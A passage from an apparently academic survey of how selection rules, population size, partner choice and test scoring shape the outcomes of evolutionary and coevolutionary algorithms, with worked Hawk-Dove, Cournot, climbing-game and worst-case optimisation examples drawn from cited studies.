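The next table shows the results of applying several common selection rules to the same game, starting from 60% hawks. In linear ranking, the higher-scoring strategy gets twice the reproductive weight of the other. In a tournament of two, the algorithm draws two individuals at random and the better one has an offspring. Tiňo and colleagues supply the formulas for these two rules and for the rules that copy the best and discard the worst. Boltzmann selection gives each individual a weight of e^(β × score), where a larger β means stronger selection.

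| Selection rule | Hawks after one generation | After two | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, with 2 added | 61.6% | 62.9% | Settles at 66.7% |
| Top half, copied twice | 100% | 100% | All hawks |
| Best tenth replaces worst tenth | 70% | 60% | Alternates |
| Linear ranking | 75% | 60% | Alternates |
| Tournament of two | 84% | 70.6% | Never settles |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 64.7% | 66.0% | Settles at 66.7% |
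| Boltzmann, β = 4 | 76.9% | 49.3% | Never settles |

The rules that use only the order of the scores all miss the equilibrium because they select just as strongly when hawks are ahead by 0.001 as when they are ahead by 1. A population can settle at the equilibrium only if selection weakens as the two scores become equal. Proportional and Boltzmann selection do weaken, because they respond to the size of the difference, but Boltzmann selection can still respond too strongly. In this game, each generation multiplies a small gap from equilibrium by about 1 − 2β/3, so the gap closes only if β is below 3. Above that, the population overshoots by more each generation until it is some distance from equilibrium.

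Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, carried out this kind of analysis for a range of methods. They chose simple symmetric games that are not zero-sum and in which, as in Hawk-Dove, proportional selection leads to an equilibrium that mixes strategies. Against that baseline they compared six alternatives:

- truncation selection, which replaces the worst individuals with copies of the best;
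- (μ, λ) selection, in which μ parents have λ offspring and the best offspring become the next parents;
- (μ + λ) selection, in which the old parents also compete for those places;
- linear ranking;
- tournaments;
- Boltzmann selection.

Only Boltzmann selection reached the mixed equilibrium, and only when selection was weak enough. Stronger selection led to cycles or chaos, meaning irregular movement in which tiny initial differences grow rapidly. At every setting, the other five methods instead produced cycles, chaos, or resting points with no justification in game theory.

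This is good evidence for part of Ficici's thesis. The payoffs were right and the scores were exact, but a choice that many programmers would treat as a technical detail changed how the population evolved. Better search wouldn't have helped, because both strategies were present from the start. Still, the result covers only small games with mixed equilibria. If one strategy were better against every opponent, all of these rules would favour it.

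The result also makes the first half of the thesis harder to interpret, because it shows that an algorithm can predictably reach an outcome that meets no sensible standard. Selecting the top half leads to a population of all hawks, but it would be odd to call "all hawks" the rule's criterion for a solution, since every hawk in that population would do better as a dove.

Failing to reach equilibrium can mean very different outcomes. When copies of the best tenth of the population replace the worst tenth, the share of hawks alternates between 60% and 70%, which may be close enough to equilibrium for many purposes. Replacing only the worst 1% with copies of the best 1% would keep it closer still.

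Truncation can also use a fixed threshold instead of a fixed share of the population. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) studies this version, in which everyone above the threshold reproduces at the same rate, and describes it as a way to model a population that avoids bad outcomes. With a threshold of 0.5 in Hawk-Dove, hawks pass as long as they make up no more than 70% of the population, and doves pass as long as hawks make up no more than 75%. Any mix with 70% hawks or fewer is then a resting state, because everyone passes. The algorithm is therefore searching for a population in which everyone meets the threshold, not for an equilibrium.

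### What a small population changes

The calculations so far treat the population as infinite, so chance plays no part. In the 1990s David Fogel and colleagues simulated Hawk-Dove with finite populations. In one set of experiments they started populations of 60, 600 and 6,000 at the equilibrium, selected the top half, and saw the populations move away from it. They concluded that the predictions of evolutionary game theory need an infinite population.

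Ficici and Pollack, in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, objected that the experiments had mixed up the effects of population size and selection method. Selecting the top half would move even an infinite population away from the equilibrium, as the 60% example shows. To isolate the effect of size, they ran their own simulations with proportional selection, choosing each parent by a spin of a simulated roulette wheel with slots proportional to the scores. Their version of the game has its equilibrium at seven-twelfths hawks, or 58.33%. They ran 100 simulations for each of five population sizes, starting each one at this equilibrium and running it for 2,000 generations.

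The average share of hawks was 57.82% in populations of 60 and 58.30% in populations of 900. All five averages were below the equilibrium by a statistically significant amount. Random errors in the spins push the number of hawks up and down equally, but selection corrects a surplus faster than a shortage, so the population spends more time with too few hawks. Ficici and Pollack calculated the size of this effect by listing every possible number of hawks and the chance of moving from each to every other. They predicted an average of 57.80% for populations of 60.

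An error of half a percentage point is small compared with the effect the selection rule can have, and it can be avoided. Ficici and Pollack tried James Baker's method, which spins the wheel once with many evenly spaced pointers, so each strategy gets its expected number of offspring, rounded up or down. With it, they could not statistically distinguish a population of 100 from the equilibrium.

Finite populations make it harder to say which solution concept an algorithm implements. With ordinary roulette-wheel selection and no mutation, chance will eventually produce a generation of all hawks or all doves, which can never change again. If the implemented concept is whatever the algorithm converges to, then strictly it is one of those two outcomes, even though the populations in the experiment hovered near the equilibrium for 2,000 generations. It is more useful to ask where the population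 spends its time over a realistic run.

In small populations, it also matters whether individuals can play themselves. Ficici and Pollack allowed it, which is common in coevolutionary algorithms but makes little sense for animals. In the game with prize 4 and cost 6, ruling it out adds one hawk to the balance point of two-thirds hawks, so a population of 12 balances at 9 hawks instead of 8. Each hawk then meets 8 hawks and 3 doves, each dove meets 9 hawks and 2 doves, and both score a total of 4. In a population of 1,200, the balance moves only from 800 hawks to 801, a negligible difference.

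### When hurting a rival pays

The extra hawk appears because each individual is part of the others' environment but not its own. The effect is much larger when a few individuals compete directly and the algorithm compares them with one another.

In one example of a Cournot oligopoly, three firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The margin, which is the price minus the cost of making one unit, equals 12 minus the firms' total output. Each firm's profit is its output times the margin.

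| Outputs | Margin | First firm's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The Nash equilibrium is 3 units each. A firm has no reason to move to 4, because its profit would fall from 9 to 8, but the move would also cut each rival's profit to 6. If the algorithm compares the three firms and copies the most profitable, it will copy the one that moved. The higher output then spreads because it lowers the rivals' profits more than the firm's own.

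To see where this stops, let one firm produce q and the other two r. The first firm's profit exceeds each rival's by

(q − r)(12 − q − 2r)

When r is 4, this equals −(q − 4)², which is never positive. A firm that produces more or less than 4 falls behind its rivals, so the attractor is an output of 4 each. Total output is then 12, the margin is zero and no firm makes a profit. Economists call this the competitive outcome and expect it when each firm is too small to affect the price. A firm could raise its profit from 0 to 4 by cutting its output to 2, but its rivals would then earn 8 each and the algorithm would discard the improvement.

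The result would be different if each firm had its own set of output rules and compared them only with each other, against the same rivals. A firm producing 3 would try 4, see its profit fall from 9 to 8, and go back to 3. The comparison wouldn't include the damage to its rivals.

The number of rules in the comparison matters too. Suppose N rules share one pool, and the algorithm puts them into random groups of three to play. One rule that produces 4 earns 8 and damages two rules in its own group, which earn 6, but all the rules in other groups earn 9. In a pool of 30, the rules that produce 3 average 8.79 and the newcomer loses. The output from which no single departure does better than the rest of the pool is

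r = 12 / (4 − 2/(N − 1))

This gives a target of 4 when the pool contains only the three competitors, 3.2 for a pool of 9 and 3.05 for a pool of 30. The target gets closer to the Nash output as the pool grows, even though the firms, the profits and the selection rule stay the same.

### Genetic algorithms that play the market

Economists ran into this problem when they used genetic algorithms, evolutionary algorithms that usually encode each candidate as a string of bits, to model how firms learn. In *Genetic Algorithm Learning and the Cobweb Model*, Arifovic (1994) simulated competitive firms that had to decide how much to produce before they knew the price. The firms updated their decision rules with a genetic algorithm, and their output converged to the level that economic theory predicts for such firms, over a wider range of conditions than with other common learning methods. In an earlier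 working paper, Arifovic describes the final output as the amount a firm would choose if it knew the market price.

Protopapas, Battaglia and Kosmatopoulos (2018), in *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games*, point out that this is the competitive outcome, not the Nash equilibrium. That outcome suited Arifovic's model, which was about competitive firms, but it would not have matched the goal of anyone who reused the algorithm to study a few large firms.

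In *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, Vriend (2000) identified the cause as the spite effect, the advantage of hurting others more than oneself. Vriend compared a genetic algorithm with social learning, in which firms learn from one another's results, to one with individual learning, in which each firm has its own set of rules and learns only from its own results. In the individual version, a firm picks one of its rules at random each round and records the profit, and the algorithm updates the rules after a fixed number of rounds. According to Protopapas and colleagues, total output and price reached their Nash values in this version, but the outputs of the individual firms did not.

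Arifovic and Maschek questioned Vriend's individual-learning result in 2006. A later analysis largely supported Vriend, attributing the competitive outcome under social learning to the spite effect and finding that individual learning can reach the Nash equilibrium.

Protopapas and colleagues then ran a larger comparison of four algorithms, using three versions of the market with 4 or 20 firms. Two of the algorithms were individual, Vriend's and a similar one that updates the rules only after every rule has been used in a game. The other two were social versions of these, in which the program pools all the firms' rules, applies selection, crossover and mutation to the whole pool, and distributes the new rules among the firms. Each firm had between 20 and 50 rules, and they ran every combination of settings 300 times.

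In the individual versions, the average output was close to the Nash value, but the firms differed widely. In one run with a Nash output of 86.9, the four firms averaged 91.8, 65.4, 93.9 and 94.0. No game in any individual run had all the firms at the Nash output. In the social versions, each firm's average was close to the Nash value, at about 87.0 in a typical run. With suitable mutation rates and enough generations, many games were exactly at the equilibrium. The paper gives detailed figures for twelve combinations of settings, and the share of such games was between 60% and 89% in eleven of them and under 6% in the other.

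Here social learning finds the Nash equilibrium and individual learning misses it, which is the reverse of Vriend's result. The size of the pool probably explains why social learning succeeds here. Four firms with 20 to 50 rules each make a pool of 80 to 200, so a rule that hurts its three current rivals gains very little relative to the rest of the pool. Protopapas and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm with a single shared pool also brought total output and price to their Nash values. Its designers, Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman (2007), warn in *On social learning and robust evolutionary algorithm design* that economists often take the settings of a genetic algorithm directly from the economic model, and that this can hinder the algorithm. A pool with exactly one rule per firm would be such a setting.

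The failure of the individual versions looks more like weak search than a wrong target. In the three-firm example, suppose the outputs are 4, 2.5 and 2.5. The total of 9 is right, but the split is wrong. The first firm earns 12 and could earn at most 12.25, while the others each earn 7.5 and could earn at most 7.56. With possible gains of about 2% or less, proportional selection would correct the outputs very slowly, and random variation in the rivals' choices could easily hide the difference. Protopapas and colleagues don't test this explanation. They credit pooling with making the firms' rules more alike, and note that it works only because all firms have the same costs. If one firm had higher costs, copying the others would give it the wrong output.

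### Scoring against the current best

Some algorithms score a strategy against only one opponent, or one set of opponents. Rezaee (2026), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Computing Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, proposes such an algorithm for games that last several rounds. It takes the players in turn, evolving each player's strategy against the best strategies found so far for the others, then updating that player's best before moving on.

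If Rezaee's algorithm searches thoroughly at each turn, it settles only when every player's strategy is a best reply to all the others, which is a Nash equilibrium. The implemented solution concept therefore matches the intended one in games where the strategies settle, but in rock-paper-scissors they never would. The algorithm also stops after a set number of generations and returns the current best strategies as an approximate equilibrium, so the user needs to check separately that no player could gain by changing strategy.

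The paper's evidence is limited to two examples. In a game with three players and three rounds, the result closely matched a reference solution from a standard mathematical method. But according to the paper, that method's solution sometimes fails the test for a Nash equilibrium, so a close match is less reassuring.

In cooperative problems, the choice of partners can change the target in a similar way.

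### Where the method runs out

Working out resting states by hand requires a list of the possible strategies. Hawk-Dove has only two, but neural networks that play checkers have too many to list. The replicator equation also leaves out mutation, so an absent strategy stays absent. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* notes that equally simple equations are no longer available once a process can introduce new strategies. Ficici and Pollack acknowledge that they studied only the smallest of games, and leave open what happens when there are about as many strategies as individuals. For a larger problem, a designer can test the selection and pairing rules on a small game with a known answer. Rules that don't reach that answer are probably a poor choice for the full problem, though reaching it doesn't guarantee that they will work there.

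Tiňo and colleagues raise a more technical doubt. Under selection of the top half, a strategy's share often doubles from one generation to the next, and so does any rounding error. If a computer stores 50 binary digits of the starting share, the result depends entirely on rounding after about 50 doublings. In some chaotic systems this does no harm, because some true path always stays close to the computed one. Tiňo and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails for several common selection rules, including truncation, tournaments and linear ranking. A rounded or finite population can land exactly on the equilibrium, stay there for a while and then leave. Under these rules, an infinite population close to the equilibrium but not exactly on it jumps away at once, so it can't follow the same path.

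They conclude that lessons from infinite populations don't carry over to finite ones when the behaviour is complex. That goes further than the proof, which shows that the two aren't guaranteed to match but not that they usually differ. For example, a population of 100 would exactly follow the twelve-generation path described earlier, since every step involves a whole number of doves. The proof is a good reason not to rely on long simulated paths, and to check predictions against runs with the population size the designer plans to use.

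Finally, some algorithms have no resting state that the population moves towards, so the procedure gives no single answer. We can still describe which states the population visits and how often. In the cycle of one-seventh, two-sevenths and four-sevenths doves, the average is exactly the equilibrium share of one-third. A designer who saved all three generations and drew players from them equally would therefore have the equilibrium mixture, but keeping only the final generation would give 14%, 29% or 57% doves, depending on when the run stopped.

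## Two goals ordinary coevolution tends to miss: the best team and the best worst case

Designers often want either the best team, meaning the combination of parts with the highest joint payoff, or the best worst case. The first goal depends on how a part performs with its best partner, and the second on how a candidate performs on its most damaging test. Ordinary coevolution scores individuals on their encounters with the current population, which may not include that partner or test. Even if it does, averaging may hide the result.

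### Dividing a problem into parts

To maximise a function f(x, y) by cooperative coevolution, a programmer creates one population of x values and another of y values. The algorithm pairs each individual with one or more partners from the other population, computes f for each pair, and usually takes the average or the maximum of the results as the individual's score.

The advantage is that each population has less to search. If x and y each have 1,000 possible values, there are a million combinations, but each population only has to choose among 1,000 values. This works best when the same x is best for every y, and it runs into difficulty when the best x depends on y.

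The best-team criterion for two parts is

S = {(x, y) : f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y′) for every x′ and every y′}

The parts of a team all receive the same payoff, so unlike the firms in the Cournot example, they can't get ahead by hurting one another. Even so, ordinary coevolution tends to miss the best team.

### The climbing game

The climbing game, a small example from research on multi-agent learning, shows why it often doesn't. Two parts each choose an action, which I'll call High, Middle or Low, and both receive the payoff in the table.

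| | Second part: High | Second part: Middle | Second part: Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part: High | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First part: Middle | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First part: Low | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best team is High with High, which earns 11. But High does terribly with a partner that chooses Middle.

Suppose both populations start with equal numbers of each action, and each individual's score is its average payoff over all partners. In the first population, High scores −6.33, Middle −5.67 and Low 1.67. In the second, High scores −6.33, Middle −7.67 and Low 3.67. Low scores highest in both populations, so it spreads and High becomes rare.

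Once almost everyone chooses Low, the first part can do better with Middle, which earns 6 instead of 5. After the first population has moved to Middle, the second part's best reply is Middle too, and the payoff rises to 7. The process stops there. A part that switched to High would bring the payoff down to −30, and switching to Low would give 0 or 6, depending on which part switched. The populations have reached a Nash equilibrium, 4 points short of the best team. (In finite populations, mutation has to keep supplying a few individuals that choose Middle, or it may die out while Low is ahead.)

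High with High is also an equilibrium, and populations that start close enough to it will reach it. If all the other partners choose Low, High has the best average once it makes up more than 5/16 (about 31%) of the partner population. If the others choose Middle, High must make up about three-quarters of the population.

### Parts that suit many partners

Wiegand's dissertation, *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2003), was the first large study of this problem. It examines whether these algorithms optimise at all. Wiegand calls the failure relative overgeneralisation, in which populations move towards regions where many strategies do well with the current partners, even if the best team is elsewhere.

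The analysis uses the discrete-time replicator equation with two infinite populations and no mutation. Each individual meets every member of the other population, and its score is its average payoff. Wiegand proves that the best team is a stable resting state if no other team equals its payoff, but so is any other team whose payoff is strictly the highest in both its row and its column. In the climbing game, the teams worth 11 and 7 meet this condition, but the team worth 5 does not, because there is a 6 in the same column.

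Which stable team the populations reach depends on where they start, and the payoffs around each team affect how likely they are to reach it. Wiegand's main example is an eight-by-eight table with two peaks, a broad one worth 75 and a narrower one worth 100. In the most extreme version, the higher peak covers 3 of the 64 cells. A part of the best team averages 29.6 over all eight partners, while a part of the 75-point team averages 57.5. As Wiegand made the higher peak narrower, more of the random starting populations ended at the lower one.

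Like the earlier comparison of selection rules, this result supports Ficici's thesis, because it comes from the difference between the average payoff over partners and the best team's payoff, and neither weak search nor missing information can explain it.

Wiegand then ran a real algorithm, with two populations of 100, on eight versions of a similar problem with peaks worth 150 and 140. Each version had 50 runs of 100,000 evaluations. In the version with the narrowest peak, no coevolutionary run escaped the lower peak. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which evolved whole answers, did significantly better in all eight versions.

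Crossover, like averaging, can keep coevolution from finding the best team. On a problem with a single peak worth 100, every random start in the infinite-population model reached the peak. When Wiegand added crossover at every mating, only 71.6% did. Another 25.9% stopped at a neighbouring team worth 99, and 2.5% at one worth 98, probably because one population lost its variety before the other, which then had to adapt to whatever partner was left.

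One remedy is to place both populations on matching grids. In Wiegand's version, each grid had 49 positions, and an individual worked only with the nine partners around its own position on the other grid. This did much better than the ordinary algorithm on a problem with two unevenly shaped peaks, although each score was still an average. Wiegand suggests that the grid keeps the two populations changing at similar speeds. It may also help that partners in one neighbourhood tend to be related, so a good combination can spread locally without suiting the whole population. The choice of partners can therefore matter as much as the choice between an average and a maximum.

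### Scoring a part by its best partner

The obvious fix is to score each part by its highest payoff with any partner. In the climbing game, High then scores 11 and Middle scores 7 in both populations, while Low scores 5 in the first and 6 in the second. High wins in both, so the populations reach the best team.

If the algorithm already tries every pair, this requires no extra evaluations, because the same payoffs give both the average and the maximum. Trying every pair from two populations of 100 takes 10,000 evaluations per generation, and trying every team from three populations of 100 takes a million. Most programmers therefore test each individual with only a sample of partners. With N partners for each individual, two populations of 100 need 200N evaluations, or 1,000 for five partners.

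The next table shows the expected score in the climbing game when each individual keeps its best score from N encounters with random partners. Each action again makes up a third of each population.

| Partners | High, first population | Middle, first | Low, first | High, second population | Middle, second | Low, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
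| 2 | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.63 | 5.37 | 3.52 | 6.63 | 3.81 | 5.52 |

Three partners are enough to put High ahead on both sides, but only if High is common. If 99% of partners choose Middle and 1% choose High, an individual that chooses High needs 232 partners for its expected score to exceed 7.

Panait, Wiegand and Luke, in *A Visual Demonstration of Convergence Properties of Cooperative Coevolution*, found the same pattern in a general model of best-of-N scoring. Larger values of N made the best team a more likely outcome, but helped little from some starting populations.

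Panait later proved in *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) that these algorithms will converge to the best team "if properly set and if given enough resources". This more optimistic result corrects the impression that they are unfit for optimisation in principle. It is less reassuring for someone with limited computing resources, since the number of partners needed can range from 3 to 232 in a game with only three actions.

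Taking the maximum also rewards luck. If payoffs are noisy and ten partners are all equally good, the best of ten encounters will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true payoff, so a part with erratic results can look better than a reliable one. Repeating each encounter and averaging the repeats before taking the maximum reduces this bias, but five repeats require five times as many encounters.

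### Mixing the average with the best

Wiegand suggests a compromise in which a part's score is

(1 − δ) × (average payoff with current partners) + δ × (payoff with the ideal partner)

δ is a number between 0 and 1. When it is 0, a part's score is the ordinary average. When it is 1, the score no longer depends on the other population, and Wiegand notes that the method is then no longer really coevolutionary. In the model with infinite populations, it converges to the best team, as long as there is only one.

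In the climbing game with equal numbers of each action, δ must exceed two-thirds for High to lead in both populations. If the partners have already converged on Middle, δ must exceed 37/41, or about 0.90. Wiegand found similar sensitivity in the two-peak problem, where a narrower high peak made a suitable δ harder to find.

In practice nobody knows a part's payoff with its ideal partner, so the algorithm has to estimate it, for example from the best result so far. A bad estimate early in the run can drive the search into a poor region, and a weak one late in the run may have no effect.

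Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2003) tested biased scoring in three problem domains in *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors* and concluded that it can help in some of them. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, they report that a value of δ fixed in advance is quite sensitive to the properties of the problem. In *Biasing Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, Panait, Luke and Wiegand (2006) present biased scoring as an answer to failures caused by the algorithm's game-theoretic nature.

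Colby and Tumer (2012) combined the bias with a difference evaluation, a way of assigning credit that estimates a part's contribution by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without that part. They estimated ideal partners from a "hall of fame", a store of good earlier individuals. The difference evaluation improved performance by up to 50%, and adding the bias raised the gain to as much as 75%.

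None of these scoring rules can help if the right parts don't exist at the same time. Wiegand proves this for a trap function, which scores strings of zeros and ones. The string of all ones is the best, but in every other string each additional one lowers the score. Suppose an algorithm divides the string among at least four populations, keeps one individual in each and changes one part at a time. Unless it starts with almost all the parts correct, it will reject every move towards the best string, because a part with all ones raises the score only when the other parts are all ones too. Larger populations don't solve the problem, since strings of zeros soon take over. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm can at least flip all the remaining zeros in a single mutation, though on a long string this might take a very long time.

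That failure comes more from how the programmer divided the problem than from the scoring. Wiegand points out that an ordinary algorithm can solve a string made of many small traps in reasonable time. The cooperative version still fails if the division splits even one trap between two populations.

### Would a robust team be better?

Wiegand also defends the usual behaviour, arguing that a designer may not want the team with the highest payoff if it fails when one member does something unexpected. Robots break down, for example, and a part that works with many partners may be more useful than one that needs a perfect partner.

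The two-peak problem partly supports this. In the version with the narrowest peak, moving either part of the best team by one step lowers the payoff from 100 to 36, while the same change to the other team lowers it only from 75 to 74. But if a one-step move is the only thing that can go wrong, the best team still has the higher average payoff until such moves happen about 40% of the time.

The defence doesn't work for the climbing game. The populations end at Middle with Middle, which is hardly robust, because the payoff also drops to −30 if one part switches to High. A first part that plays Middle averages −5.67 with a partner that chooses at random, barely better than High's −6.33. Low is the safe choice, but selection moves the populations away from it.

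A designer who wants robust teams can score them directly on their average payoff over the likely faults, such as a broken servo or a teammate that makes mistakes. Scoring them with partners from the coevolving population doesn't measure this, because those partners aren't a sample of the likely faults.

### Why best replies never reach the best worst case

When the goal is the best worst case, the second population consists of opponents. Branke and Rosenbusch (2008), in *New Approaches to Coevolutionary Worst-Case Optimization*, mention scheduling as an application. One population can hold work schedules and the other can hold possible machine failures. The designer wants the schedule that is least disrupted by its worst failure.

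Coevolution looks well suited to this, since the failures evolve to become more damaging. To see what can go wrong, recall the earlier table, in which the payoffs on t1, t2 and t3 were 10, 10 and 0 for A, 4 for B every time, 0, 1 and 9 for C, and 3 for D every time. B has the best worst case. Suppose that each population in turn moves to its best reply to the other:

1. The candidates are all A. A's lowest payoff is 0, on t3, so the tests become t3.
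2. The best candidate on t3 is C, with 9, so the candidates become C.
3. C's lowest payoff is 0, on t1, so the tests become t1.
4. The best candidate on t1 is A, with 10, and the cycle starts again.

B never appears because it isn't the best reply to any test. A beats it on t1 and t2, and C beats it on t3.

Best replies cycle because the highest payoff a candidate can guarantee is 4, while the lowest limit a test can put on payoffs is 9. B never gets less than 4, and every candidate gets 4 or less on some test. No candidate gets more than 9 on t3, while t1 and t2 both allow 10. Best replies can't settle on one candidate and one test, because the payoff would have to be both the highest that test allows, which is at least 9, and that candidate's lowest on any test, which is at most 4.

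The same argument applies to any table. The candidates' guarantee is never higher than the tests' guarantee. If it is lower, no candidate and test are best replies to each other, so an algorithm that keeps switching to best replies never settles. If the two guarantees are equal, the game has a saddle point, which is a candidate and a test that are best replies to each other. That candidate has the best worst case, and the algorithm can stay at that pair.

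The designer should care about 4 and not 9 because the schedule is fixed before the machine breaks down. If the designer could choose the schedule after seeing the breakdown, it would always be possible to get at least 9.

### Why the two populations need different scores

The traditional approach scores both sides by their own worst case. A candidate's score is its lowest payoff against the current tests. A test is scored by the highest payoff any current candidate gets on it, where lower is better for the test. This approach only suits games with a saddle point.

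With the complete table, the rule starts well, because B scores best among the candidates and t3 scores best among the tests. But t3 then spreads, and once the other tests are gone, C looks best because its lowest observed payoff is 9. When C has replaced the other candidates, t1 becomes the most damaging test, and the populations return to the cycle.

To recognise B, the algorithm needs t3 to expose A's weakness and t1 or t2 to expose C's. It should choose tests that preserve the information separating candidates with a good worst case from the rest, rather than tests with the best worst case of their own.

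Scoring the two sides differently can also serve goals other than the pure worst case. Halck and Dahl (2000), in *Asymmetric Co-Evolution for Imperfect-Information Zero-Sum Games*, designed an asymmetric algorithm whose scores fit the goal of game-theoretically optimal play. They argue that earlier methods often relied on unwarranted assumptions about how strong the players were. Their algorithm worked well on a game with a known optimal strategy, which is encouraging but only one test.

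Branke and Rosenbusch credit Jensen with showing that the symmetric rule fails on worst-case problems that lack a saddle point, and with proposing an alternative. For each candidate, Jensen's rule ranks the tests from least to most damaging. A test's score is the highest rank it gets for any candidate, plus a small bonus if it gets that rank for several. A test can therefore survive by exposing one candidate, even if all the others do well on it. In the A-B-C-D table, t3 is the most damaging test for A and t1 is the most damaging for C, so t1 and t3 score higher than t2. If t1 and t3 both survive, B is the best candidate.

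Branke and Rosenbusch give an example in which the symmetric rule badly underrates a test. Six solutions score 9, 2, 9, 9, 8 and 10 on the test, where lower is better. It is the worst test for three of them, including the solution with the best worst case. But the symmetric rule rates a test by the lowest score any solution gets on it, and one poor solution scores 2. The test therefore ties for last place and will probably disappear, although it ranks first under Jensen's rule.

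### Four ways to keep useful tests

Jensen's rule scores tests one at a time, so several can survive that all expose the same weakness. Branke and Rosenbusch propose four rules that build up a set of tests, each beginning with the test that is worst for the best-looking solution:

- Worst Case goes through the solutions from best to worst and adds each one's worst test if it isn't already in the set.
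- Average Greedy adds the test that brings the solutions' observed worst cases closest, on average, to their values against all the current tests.
- Distance Greedy adds the test that most increases the gap between the best solution and its nearest rival.
- Ranking Greedy adds the test that makes the ranking of solutions most similar to the ranking against all the current tests.

Average Greedy works well on the A-B-C-D table. All three tests are equally bad for B, so suppose Average Greedy starts with t3. The lowest observed payoffs are then 0 for A, 4 for B, 9 for C and 3 for D. Adding t1 would lower C's lowest payoff to 0, adding t2 would lower it to 1, and adding another copy of t3 would change nothing. The rule therefore picks t1, and t1 and t3 together show that B is best. Average Greedy would also identify B if it started with t1 or t2, because it would then add t3, which reveals A's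 payoff of 0.

### What happened on two test functions

Branke and Rosenbusch compared the rules on two functions of a solution s and a test t. Solutions evolve to minimise the function, and tests evolve to maximise it. For both functions, the worst test for a solution is t = s, and the best solution is s = 0.

The first function is F₁(s, t) = 2st − t². It has a saddle point at (0, 0), because when t = 0, F₁ is 0 for every s, so no solution gains by moving away from s = 0.

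The second function is more rugged and has no saddle point. When t = 0, the function is s² − 3|s|, so a solution can lower the value from 0 to −2.25 by moving from s = 0 to s = 1.5. If the test then moves to t = 1.5, the value rises to about 0.78, which is worse for the solution than staying at s = 0. Solutions therefore keep moving away from the right answer, s = 0, for an advantage that disappears once the tests adapt.

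Each population had 10 parents and 20 offspring, and the results are averages over 400 runs. On the first function, every rule except Jensen's converged to the best solution, though the symmetric rule was slower than the new rules. Jensen's rule also converged with a larger population.

On the second function, no rule converged. Average Greedy and Ranking Greedy came closest, followed by Distance Greedy and Jensen's rule. Worst Case began very well and then got much worse. This may be because a few tests were the worst ones for all the solutions, so the remaining places went to random tests. The symmetric rule ended with solutions worse than the random ones it started with.

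| Scoring rule for tests | Correlation between apparent and true quality | Share of the top ten solutions still in the top ten after test selection |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.73 | 54% |
| Jensen | 0.80 | 81% |
| Worst Case | 0.71 | 48% |
| Distance Greedy | 0.84 | 84% |
| Average Greedy | 0.89 | 87% |
| Ranking Greedy | 0.90 | 92% |

These figures are for the second function after 100 generations. They suggest that preserving information about the solutions helps, but Ranking Greedy preserved the ranking best and still didn't find better solutions than Average Greedy.

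On the second function, a better criterion helps but isn't enough. The symmetric rule gives the tests the wrong target, and changing that target makes a large difference. But the greedy rules have a sensible target and still miss the answer, because each solution has its own worst test and a new solution may not meet that test for several generations. Branke and Rosenbusch could reduce this lack of information without changing the scoring. Their results were best when the tests' mutation steps were a little more than twice as large as the solutions', which let tests overtake the solutions and push them back towards 0.

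Two test functions in which each side is a single number are a narrow basis for choosing a method, and Branke and Rosenbusch call for more test problems. Branke continued this work with Stuermer, Bucci, Funes and Popovici in *Analysis of coevolution for worst-case optimization* (2009).

### The price of finding the worst test

All of these rules use the same table of results, so switching from the symmetric rule to a greedy one needs no extra encounters. With 30 solutions and 30 tests, the table takes up to 900 evaluations per generation. The greedy rules need more calculation to choose the tests, but this usually adds little to the total running time if each evaluation is a long simulation.

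The alternative is a nested search, which looks separately for each candidate's worst test. If each search tries 1,000 tests, 30 candidates need 30,000 evaluations. Coevolution avoids most of these evaluations by letting candidates share tests, which is most reliable when many candidates have the same weaknesses. Sharing is less reliable on Branke and Rosenbusch's functions, where no two solutions have the same worst test.

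A designer can use coevolution for most of the run, then search separately for the worst test for each of the few best candidates. The candidates that look best at the end often haven't been evaluated on their worst test yet. Even 1,000 extra tests for each of five finalists would add only 5,000 evaluations, about as many as six generations of the coevolutionary run.

### Recent work on min-max problems

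Problems without a saddle point are still difficult. Yang, Mei and Zhai (2023) say that existing methods have fundamental trouble converging on them, and that slow simulations add to the difficulty. Their own method combines coevolution with efficient global optimisation, which fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next simulation. They tested it on eight benchmark functions. If one simulation takes an hour, avoiding a few hundred of them saves far more time than fitting the model takes.

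Antoniou (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Optimizing Pessimistic Bilevel Problems and Min-Max Problems*, models the problem as a leader choosing a solution and a follower responding with the worst case. Because this definition fixes the order of moves, the method doesn't need to look for a saddle point. Antoniou's algorithm combines differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones, with a probability model of where good answers lie. On standard test functions and an engineering problem, it performed about as well as a leading existing method. This makes it a useful alternative, but the results don't show that it avoids the heavy computation of the inner search.

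Other researchers analyze simple algorithms mathematically to find how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. In *Runtime Analysis of a Co-Evolutionary Algorithm*, Hevia Fajardo, Lehre and Lin (2023) showed that an algorithm can find the solution with the best worst case, then quickly lose it and move away from it. A simple archive greatly reduced the resulting losses. Checking whether a run ever reaches the goal therefore isn't enough, because the last generation may be worse than an earlier one.

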